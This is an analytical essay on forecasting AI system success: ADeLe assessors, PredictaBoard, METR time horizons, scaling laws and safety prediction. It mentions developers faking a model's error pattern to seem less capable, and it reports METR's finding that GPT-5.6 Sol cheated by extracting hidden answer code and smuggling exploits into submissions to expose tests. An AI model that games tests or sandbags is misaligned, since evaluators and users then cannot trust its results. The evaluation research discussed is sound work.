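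A predictor in everyday use would also have to deal with the kinds of questions that the researchers removed. They cut more than a quarter of the original 21,996, mostly because GPT-4o judged them ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, or because the graders disagreed. The researchers argue that errors in rating and grading make their results too low. That may be true for clear questions, but removing the others probably raised the results.

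### Stronger models and other kinds of task

The most capable model in the study, the December 2024 version of o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Some of the strongest models have estimated abilities above 5, although the ratings stop at 5+, because the fitted curve is extended beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, and they give this point as much weight as all the others combined. The estimated abilities of the best models therefore depend partly on that assumption.

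The ADeLe Team propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for questions now rated 5. This would extend the scales without changing the older ratings, but it also requires harder questions, because an assessor has very few failures to learn from when a model answers nearly everything correctly. In their 2026 account, the team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they developed version 1.0, and they invite other researchers to help define new versions. They also claim high accuracy on completely new tasks and benchmarks. The account's chart shows results for familiar and unseen tasks that are almost identical to the preprint's, but it omits unseen benchmarks, where the preprint's results were weakest.

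ADeLe so far covers only text questions with a clear right answer. It excludes tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, which include much of what people ask chatbots to write. Few of the benchmarks involve interaction or decisions that depend on earlier events, and the rubrics do not cover images or robotics. A post by one of the paper's co-authors, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, looks forward to scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

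Publishing the rubrics also makes cheating easier. A developer who wanted a model to seem less capable could use them to choose which questions it fails, to produce a believable pattern of errors. Zhou and colleagues mention this risk. An assessor trained on such results would learn the faked pattern.

### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

Each new model needs its own ADeLe assessor, and running a large model on all 16,108 questions can take hundreds or thousands of hours of processor time. Zhou and colleagues offer a version with 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same ability profiles. They made it by randomly removing most of the questions whose ratings closely resemble those of other questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks, so that testing takes less computation.

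An earlier method needs far fewer answers from the new model. *100 instances is all you need* starts from the question-by-question results of models already tested and selects a small reference set of questions. It then trains one "generic" assessor for all the models, which forecasts a model's success on a question from features of the question, such as embeddings, and the model's results on the reference set. A tester runs a new model on only the reference questions, and the assessor forecasts its success on others.

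The average over 100 random questions gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for a model that is right 70% of the time. The generic assessor can make a better forecast from 100 answers because it has learned from older models which questions tend to be answered correctly together. If models that fail a certain reference question about chemistry also tend to fail other chemistry questions, a wrong answer to that question lowers the predicted chance of success on the others.

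That saving depends on the new model failing in roughly the same ways as the old ones. An assessor trained only on models that answer immediately might misjudge the first model that reasons at length. ADeLe avoids this problem by learning from each model separately, but it therefore needs many answers from each one.

The other weakness is unfamiliar questions, on which the 2024 assessors did worse. Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite that work as one of several examples of assessors that extrapolate poorly, and their own results with word embeddings on unseen benchmarks suggest the same problem. Those results may not apply to the 100-question method, because their assessors used a simple kind of embedding and thousands of answers from a single model. The method also doesn't require embeddings, so a generic assessor could use demand ratings to describe the question and the 100 reference answers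 to describe the model. Forecasts for a new model might then require only 100 of its answers and depend less on topic.

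## What predictability costs in capability

An assessor forecasts the failures of an existing system. Someone choosing between systems, or training a new one, may also have to trade capability for predictability, because the system whose failures are easiest to foresee may not be the one that succeeds most often.

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", but claim in the introduction only that more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal". By the introduction's standard, a buyer should choose the more predictable of two systems that perform equally well. The abstract implies that a buyer should also accept worse performance in exchange for predictability and, taken literally, sets no limit on how much worse.

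The argument for the stronger claim is that predictability should come first because it is crucial for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety. But performance is crucial too, since a system that always fails is predictable but useless. If predictability is a precondition for safe use, a system needs enough of it to be used safely. The argument doesn't justify giving up accuracy for more predictability beyond that point.

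Zhou and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this in places. In the preprint's caption to the six-car illustration, they asked which car was "the most predictable and hence better". In the journal caption, they ask only which scenarios are easy to predict. Both abstracts keep the priority claim, but the journal article also has a section on trade-offs, where they say they ultimately want a useful system and a good predictor for it.

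They may also mean "prioritised" as advice about research, since they call for a paradigm shift in how people design, select and use AI systems. That advice is easier to defend, because developers have put far more work into performance than into predictability. But it still needs evidence comparing what extra work on predictors achieves with what extra work on the systems achieves, and the article doesn't offer any.

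### Capable systems can be easier to forecast

The complaints example already showed that predictability can't be the only aim, since a router that is always wrong is fully predictable. It also included a router that behaved very simply but whose failures were hard to foresee. Zhou and colleagues explain that, in general, this happens because the predictor has to learn whatever the base system has failed to learn about its task.

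This also means that a more capable system can be easier to forecast. If the router had learned to tell the departments apart, the predictor would have less to work out. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily reduce predictability, and whether it does in a given case has to be tested.

### How costly an error has to be

Suppose someone must choose between two systems. The erratic system is right 80% of the time, and no available predictor can tell which answers are wrong. The predictable system is right only 70% of the time, but a predictor foresees every failure. A correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses *c*, and withholding a question from the system costs nothing. The average gains per question are

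erratic system: 0.8 − 0.2*c*

predictable system: 0.7

The predictable system gives no wrong answers because the user withholds the 30% of questions on which it would fail. It is the better choice when *c* is greater than 0.5, meaning that a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. When *c* is above 4, the erratic system is worse than no system at all.

For brainstorming, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, *c* may be close to zero, and the erratic system is the better choice. For drug doses, *c* is far above 0.5. The example therefore supports neither of the article's claims as a general rule. The "all else being equal" claim doesn't apply because the systems differ in performance, and strictly prioritizing predictability leads to the wrong choice whenever errors do little harm.

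The figure of 0.5 also depends on generous assumptions:

| Change to the example | The predictable system is better when *c* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Each forecast costs 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Each withheld question costs 0.5 | 1.25 |
| The predictor foresees only half of the failures | 2 |
| A person takes over each withheld question, for a net gain of 0.2 | 0.2 |

The quality of the predictor matters most, because predictable failures are of little benefit to a user who has no good predictor. If the predictor predicts fewer than about 42% of the failures, the predictable system is never the best option, whatever the value of *c*. When errors are serious enough that the erratic system isn't worth using, the predictable one isn't worth using either.

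The harm from withholding questions from an AI system also depends on whether someone else can answer them. An operator with skilled staff on hand can withhold many questions, but a parent using a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask.

### Comparing systems when the stakes are unknown

People who publish evaluations rarely know how serious an error will be for each user. Zhou and colleagues suggest plotting systems by accuracy and predictability and looking for the Pareto frontier. A system is on this frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

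Zhou and colleagues give the example of two agents from the Animal-AI Olympics. Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. They write that a Pareto plot could place Juohmaru as preferable, but the plot can't do this by itself, since each agent is better on one measure. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy the extra predictability is worth. That decision may be easy here, because the two agents had similar success rates.

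A Pareto plot of capability and predictability doesn't reliably remove useless systems. If the only options are an erratic system and one that always fails, both are on the frontier, because nothing beats the failing system on predictability. The failing system leaves the frontier only when the comparison includes another perfectly predictable system that sometimes succeeds.

The accuracy-rejection curve combines the two qualities in a way closer to actual use. The evaluator withholds the questions with the lowest forecasts first and plots the system's accuracy on the rest. For the erratic system, the curve is flat at 80%, because withholding questions at random doesn't help. For the predictable system, it starts at 70%, reaches 80% when the evaluator has withheld 12.5% of the questions, and reaches 100% when the evaluator has withheld 30%.

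Zhou and colleagues suggest the area under this curve as a single score that doesn't require choosing a threshold. The area is 0.80 for the erratic system and about 0.95 for the predictable one. But if each error subtracts only 0.2, the erratic system gains 0.76 per question and the predictable one gains 0.70, so the worse choice has the higher score. The area gives every rejection rate equal weight, although half of those rates mean rejecting more than half the questions. This weighting stays the same whatever the stakes, so it may not suit any user.

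### PredictaBoard

The PredictaBoard benchmark, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, compares pairs of model and assessor by their predictably valid region, the share of questions a pair can accept while keeping its error rate within a stated tolerance.

The two imaginary systems show what scores well on this measure. The last two columns of the table describe a model that is also right 70% of the time but has an imperfect assessor. Those figures use the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier ADeLe calculation.

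| Error tolerance | Erratic system (80% right) | Predictable system (70% right) | 70% right, assessor's AUROC 0.84 | 70% right, assessor's AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 88% | 82% | 71% |
| 10% | 0% | 78% | 53% | 27% |
| 5% | 0% | 74% | 30% | 7% |

At a tolerance of 20%, the erratic system ranks first because its error rate is low enough for a user to accept every output. At 10%, its score drops to zero. A system that always fails has a perfect Brier score but would score zero at every tolerance in the table, so this measure avoids the main objection to ranking systems by predictability alone.

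Scoring a model and its assessor as a pair makes sense because the share of questions a user can safely hand over depends on both. Scoring the model alone would give another average, and scoring the assessor alone would favour whoever picked the model with the most obvious failures. Pair scores also let researchers work on models and assessors separately. The benchmark includes question-by-question results for its models and code for its baseline assessors, so someone can improve an assessor without running any of the models, or test a new model with existing types of assessor. The drawback is that when one pair outscores another, the scores don't show whether the model or the assessor made the difference, unless the pairs have one of the two in common.

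Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models with several baseline assessors, all based on text embeddings. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and tested them on another part. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that mostly test reasoning, for unfamiliar questions.

On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs did well when 80% of the accepted answers had to be correct. When the requirement rose to 90% or 95%, the share of questions they could accept fell sharply. The table above shows why this is likely with any moderately good assessor. At an error tolerance of 20%, the assessor has to raise accuracy only a little if the model is right 70% of the time. At 5%, it must find a group of questions on which the model almost never fails, and even with an AUROC of 0.84, that group is rather small.

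The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so a single leaderboard would be misleading. For example, a hospital that needed 95% accuracy could choose poorly if it used a ranking based on 80%.

The best pairs of model and assessor consistently included models with high average accuracy. This is some evidence against a general conflict between capability and predictability, though not strong evidence, because the measure favours accurate models. If a model gets 82% of questions right, even a useless assessor can accept every answer and stay within a 20% error tolerance. Finding out whether accurate models also fail more predictably would require comparing each pair with the same model paired with an uninformative assessor.

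On BIG-Bench Hard, the pairs could accept fewer questions, and the best pairs were not the ones that had done best on MMLU-Pro. Testing on familiar questions was therefore a poor way to choose a pair for unfamiliar ones. Users would also have to set the assessor's threshold before they know which answers are right, and a threshold that keeps errors below 10% on one benchmark may allow many more errors on another.

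These results probably understate how predictable the models were. In the ADeLe study, assessors that used word embeddings also did badly on unseen benchmarks, while assessors that used demand ratings did much better. A different assessor might have accepted far more of the same models' answers.

### Newer predictors and an open contest

PredictaBoard allows assessors to use a model's internal activations, but Pacchiardi and colleagues tested only assessors based on text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does use activations. Its linear probes forecast success from a weighted sum of them, taken after the model has processed a question but before it writes anything. The alternative, running the model several times on each question and counting how often it succeeds, takes much more computation.

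The probes could extract information about likely success on mathematics and programming questions. Difficulty varied between models and with how a model generated its answers, and it differed from human judgements of difficulty. A user would therefore probably need a new probe after changing the model or its settings.

The probes also helped with routing, which means sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that routing with the probes matched the accuracy of a high-compute option at 70% lower cost. It also reports cases in which unreliable probes limited the results.

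A contest at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, tests predictors on unfamiliar benchmarks, where PredictaBoard's baselines performed poorly. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each entry is a program that receives a question and a description of an AI system, and estimates the probability that the system will answer correctly, without running it. The description includes the software that runs the model and how much reasoning the model may do, since either can change the result. Submissions close on 20 November 2026, according to the lab's notice *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

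The program forecasts first with no results from the new benchmark, then with 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results. It can choose which results to see, but it is never scored on those questions. The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores, with a weight of 0.1 for the first and last and 0.2 for each of the others. In the organisers' illustration, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31, which gives a final score of 0.14.

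Some of the improvement in a forecaster's Brier score could come just from learning how often a system is right. For a system that gets 90% of a benchmark right, switching from a constant forecast of 0.5 to one of 0.9 would lower the score from 0.25 to 0.09. A low final score would be more informative next to the score of a program that always forecasts each system's average accuracy.

Unlike PredictaBoard, the contest scores only the predictor. Stanford AIMS Lab chooses the AI systems, so entrants can't improve their scores by picking one that fails in obvious ways. This makes the comparison of predictors fairer, but it gives model developers no reward for building systems that are easier to predict.

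### Training systems to fail predictably

Developers could change the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, so that errors on easy tasks count for more than errors on hard ones. The model's failures should then become more concentrated on tasks where people expect them. Zhou and colleagues repeat this proposal from the *Nature* study of errors on easy questions.

Retraining with the new penalty could lower average accuracy and still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the model gets 70% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each. If retraining changes these figures to 90% and 5%, average accuracy falls from 50% to 47.5%. (All these figures are invented.) If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses one, a sensible user of either version accepts only the answers to easy questions, and retraining doubles the average gain per question from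 0.2 to 0.4 points. The retrained version is better whenever an error loses more than about 0.11 points.

Making a model more predictable may not reduce its accuracy. If retraining raised accuracy on easy questions and left it at 30% on hard ones, the model would become both more accurate and more predictable. A trade-off arises only if improving on easy questions uses training or capacity that would otherwise have gone to hard ones. The benefit depends on someone using the fact that errors are concentrated on hard questions. Participants in the *Nature* study didn't reject more answers as questions got harder, so a more predictable model might help them little unless a reject rule did it for them.

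A second proposal is to train models to abstain from tasks beyond their abilities, possibly using human judgements of difficulty as a guide. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, abstaining can never raise a model's score, and it lowers the score whenever the model withholds an answer that would have been right. Developers who want a high score therefore have an incentive to train the model to guess. If the benchmark subtracts *c* for each error, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of success is above a threshold, much like the GPT-3 reject rule. With *c* at 4, the threshold is 80%.

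That policy needs a decent estimate of the chance of success, and models not trained to give one often don't. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and, separately, attempted the task. The researchers excluded reasoning models unless reasoning was turned off, because such a model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate.

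Overestimates make a model answer when it should abstain. If *c* is 4 and a model with a 60% chance of success forecasts 85%, it answers and loses 1 point on average, whereas abstaining would score 0. If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, developers can correct its forecasts afterwards, as with the GPT-3 assessor. Forecasts that fail to separate successes from failures are harder to correct. *RPRA* (2026) tested whether language models could predict, from a question and a general marking guide, how another model would score their answers. Smaller models typically did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Reasoning models often did better, but results varied greatly between datasets.

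Neither of these experiments trained a model to abstain, so they can't show whether such training reduces capability. They do suggest that the training would have to improve the models' forecasts as well as their willingness to decline. A small model that learned only to decline more often would give up many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

The third method trains a neural network to predict its own internal states in addition to doing its main task. A network can get better at this by making those states simpler. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which networks trained this way became less complex and used their parameters more efficiently, and suggest that such networks may also be more predictable. But simplicity may not be enough, as with the router that sends every complaint to the same department. A network whose internal states are easy to predict can still make mistakes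 that are hard to foresee. Putting too much weight on the additional task could also harm performance, since the easiest states to predict are ones that never change, and a network whose states never change can't respond to its input.

Zhou and colleagues also hope that interpretability research will help. If researchers can identify what parts of a network represent, they could alter those representations to make a particular system more predictable for a particular assessor. The article gives no figures for how much this or the other methods would affect accuracy. To measure the effect, developers could train two versions of the same model on the same budget, one with the method and one without, and fit a new assessor to each. They could then compare the two versions' accuracy and the share of unfamiliar questions each could accept at several error tolerances.

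## Forecasting long agent tasks and models not yet trained

The predictors in the earlier cases mostly forecast single answers from systems already tested. Two further cases in the journal article by Zhou and colleagues extend forecasting to agents attempting software tasks that would take a person minutes, hours or days, and to language models that nobody has trained yet.

### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, forecasts an agent's success on a task from the time a skilled person would need for it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to agents, and reported each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3 this was about 110 minutes. This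 figure measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's running time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the chance of success as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

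METR has each agent attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, then fits h and β by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. This is the same as minimising log loss, another strictly proper scoring rule. Many of the tasks are similar, so METR gives less weight to each task from a large family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

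METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, on an older suite of 170 tasks. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. On this curve the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two figures imply

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

For a task that takes a person one hour, the forecast is therefore 1/(1 + (60/289)^0.585), or about 71%.

A user who wants such a forecast must first know how long the task would take a human. Where METR had no timed attempts, its researchers estimated the time, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. For a task estimated at one hour, the agent's chance of success is 53% if the task actually takes four hours and 85% if it takes 15 minutes.

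### Does failure accumulate step by step?

Zhou and colleagues say that this predictability comes from a geometric series. Longer tasks have more steps, the agent may fail at each one, and its chances of success at each step multiply. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) works out what follows if the failure rate is constant for each minute a human would take to do the task. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

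For Claude Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes instead of 27. The two curves also disagree at other lengths:

| Human time for the task | METR's curve (β = 0.585) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

So a geometric series doesn't produce the logistic curve that the article adopts. Each point on the curve comes from whole tasks of a given length, so the curve doesn't show when during a task an agent fails, though the article suggests using it to see whether a model is likely to fail before, say, the four-minute mark.

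The 27-minute figure is now out of date. METR has since moved to a larger task suite, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fit that had made the curves too shallow and the 80% horizons too short. The constant-rate predictions below use the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's fit (95% interval) |
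|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon nearly doubled without any change in the model. For the first two models, the constant-rate prediction is now inside the interval, so neither alone is strong evidence against Ord's model.

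In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. It accepted a new analysis that had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter for whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises. The rate fell for every model. Ord was persuaded by this shared direction rather than by the closeness of the fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Fitted to the same data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and Ord concludes that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

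*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve steps. In the Bradley–Terry model, used to rate players in games such as chess, a player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two players' strengths. METR's formula has the same form, h^β/(h^β + t^β), so it can be read as treating the agent and the task as opponents, with longer tasks being stronger opponents.

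### Mixed tasks and repeated runs

Ord had already mentioned another possibility in a 2025 footnote. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can hide a constant failure rate. Suppose 40% of tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. Average success would then be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, the same as the first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, although the failure rate within each task never changes. Hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the successes at longer lengths are mainly on easy tasks.

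Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this is always possible when β is 1 or less. The falling failure rate that Ord accepted may therefore come from the mix of tasks. A horizon curve of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

If an agent's failure rate is constant during a task, it is as likely to succeed four times in a row as to succeed once at a similar task four times as long. This holds for both hard and easy tasks, so it also holds for any mixture of them. If the agent has to succeed in all four attempts, its 50% horizon should therefore be a quarter as long, and even shorter if the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found a smaller reduction in METR's data, by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4.

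On this evidence the failure rate may rise as a task goes on. Zhao notes that difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time a task takes a human. In Zhao's own analysis, the results for all five leading models in the older data were inconsistent with a constant or falling failure rate. The newer data gave a similar result for most leading models, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, which is a further reason to wait for others to check the result.

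A cleaner test is to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with artificial tasks and more than 10,000 runs. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold shape, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The study compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, so it doesn't rule out the Weibull or logistic curve. It does suggest that Zhou and colleagues' explanation works for some tasks made of many similar steps, though METR's curve can't confirm it for real software work.

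For forecasting, the agreement between repeated attempts at a task may matter more than the shape of the curve. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows only that a task is near the horizon would predict 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25. One who also knew which third each task belonged to would score 0.08 or less, if those results held up in further attempts. Most of the uncertainty that looks like chance when only task length is known is therefore epistemic, and an assessor with better features could remove some of it.

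### Few long tasks and noisy times

METR's current suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Even below that limit, a few results can change an estimate substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell to about 7 hours. The drop came almost entirely from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a machine learning research benchmark, because the model had done unusually well on them.

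The fit is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure there carries a heavy penalty and makes the whole fitted curve shallower. Better performance on short tasks can therefore reduce the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure. METR tested this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, as expected, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

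Errors in the measured human times also affect the horizons. METR usually averages the times of successful expert attempts, but about one attempt in five is off by more than a factor of three. The longest recorded times are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

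METR also compared curves by how well they predicted families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. METR's usual curve and the Weibull did about equally well, so this test doesn't settle which of the two to use at high reliability.

The forecasts also do not carry over easily to other work. The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

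### Three horizons for one model

As of 6 October 2026, the last logged update to METR's published horizons was from 8 May. In June, METR (2026) released a separate evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

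The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

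In the terms of Predictable AI, the first and third rows use different validity indicators: whether the agent did the task within the rules, and whether its work passed the tests. An employer who wants working software needs a forecast of whether the agent will do the task within the rules. An assessor trained on test results alone would forecast whether the work will pass the tests, and might look accurate while sending the employer a lot of useless code.

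If runs with cheating are excluded, the success rate shows only how often the agent succeeds when it does not cheat. Excluding them also changes the mix of tasks, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon.

METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A forecast for a new workplace would therefore have to account for how the agent tends to behave there, as well as how long the task is.

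### Forecasts for models that do not exist

Time horizons also support a simple forecast about future models. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Under Ord's original model, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. METR's current figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show a sixfold gap between the two horizons, which would make the delay about 18 months. Such a forecast extrapolates from the date alone and doesn't account for how developers will build the next model.

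Scaling laws use the planned resources instead. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues described how a language model's test loss falls with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in new text. For computing power C, the law has the form

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α,

where C₀ and α are constants fitted to past training runs. With α at about 0.05, as in their results, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%. Plotted with both axes on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line. A developer whose small model has a loss of 3.00, and whose next model has 2.67 after ten times the computing, can extend the line and forecast 1.89 at 10,000 times the original budget. Later versions of the law add a constant for the part of the loss that no model could remove, which is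 the aleatoric uncertainty of the text itself.

Zhou and colleagues call test loss highly predictable and treat "test loss, or accuracy" as the indicator in this case. But loss and accuracy are not interchangeable. Few users care about a language model's loss, and in the preprint's example of this case, a company wants to know how its next model will do on benchmarks.

### From loss to task performance

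Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token has the same independent chance of being right, the chances multiply, as in Ord's model of agents:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer who scored small models only on whether the whole answer was correct would see almost all failures and have no trend to extrapolate. Larger models would then seem to gain the ability suddenly.

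Researchers disagree about how often such jumps are real. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with measures that give partial credit, improvement often looked smooth.

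That reply helps a forecaster, who can track the chance that each token is right and calculate the chance for the whole answer. But the jump is still important. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the validity indicator that matters. Small errors in the forecast for each token also grow in the forecast for the whole answer. If the forecast for each token is 95% and the true chance is 93%, the forecast for the whole answer is 60% and the true chance is 48%.

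Multiple-choice questions need a different conversion, because the model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Predicting the correct answer better therefore does not guarantee a higher score. For example, if the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the model can go from right to wrong.

Developers have still made some successful forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers (2024) first forecast the loss on correct benchmark answers and then converted it into accuracy, using a curve fitted partly to older models. But developers choose which forecasts to publish, so we can't tell from these cases how often the method works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable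 for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### Averages and single questions

A forecast of a benchmark score can be very accurate without showing which questions the model will get wrong. If a future model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score will almost certainly be between 67% and 73%, but the failures could be on any of the questions. Such a forecast is enough for a company deciding whether to pay for a training run, but not for a user deciding which questions to ask.

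Zhou and colleagues report growing interest in scaling laws that predict performance on single instances, with ADeLe as one starting point. An ADeLe assessor learns from a model's own answers, and a model that has not been trained has none. A developer could instead forecast the new model's abilities from those of earlier models and compare them with the demands of each question. Errors in the forecast abilities would carry over to every question, and the developer would have few large training runs to base the forecast on.

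The article also warns that researchers may try different input or output variables until they find something predictable. With dozens of benchmarks and several ways to score each, some scores will follow a smooth curve by luck. Researchers could guard against this by naming the benchmark and scoring rule before training starts and by publishing failed forecasts.

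## Forecasting whether a system will act safely

None of the seven cases in Zhou and colleagues' article forecasts safety, although they name it beside performance as something to predict and list it among their five reasons for wanting predictions. Six cases concern whether an agent or a language model will complete a task or answer correctly, and the other, on scaling laws, concerns test loss or accuracy. Safety comes up mainly in their list of ten example problems, which includes content moderation and a marketing speech that must not contain offensive content. They also note that researchers have rarely predicted bias for individual requests, and usually estimate it for whole populations or block biased outputs with a filter.

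Forecasts of correctness are not enough to predict safety. The article suggests using ADeLe's forecasts to mark out areas where safety is guaranteed, but ADeLe predicts only whether an answer will be right. That helps when the harm comes from a mistake, such as a wrong drug dose. When someone asks how to make a dangerous substance, a correct answer causes the harm, so a predicted 95% chance of success means a harmful answer is likely.

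### Judging the prompt, the output or the model

In the content moderation example, a company releases a language model to the public and inspects every prompt to predict whether the model's output will break the company's safety policies. If it predicts a violation, the company rejects the prompt.

Three tools could help guard against unsafe responses. A prompt filter checks whether the request is harmful or is a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety training. An output filter checks the finished response. A forecast, as Predictable AI uses the term, estimates how this particular model would respond to the prompt before it answers.

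An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. The model refuses 960 of those and gives a harmful answer to the other 40. It also gives a harmful answer to ten ordinary prompts. If each tool worked perfectly, the results would be:

| Tool | Prompts or outputs blocked | Harmful answers prevented | Times the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 1,000 | 40 of 50 | 99,000 |
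| Output filter | 50 | 50 of 50 | 100,000 |
| Forecast of this model's behaviour | 50 | 50 of 50 | 99,950 |

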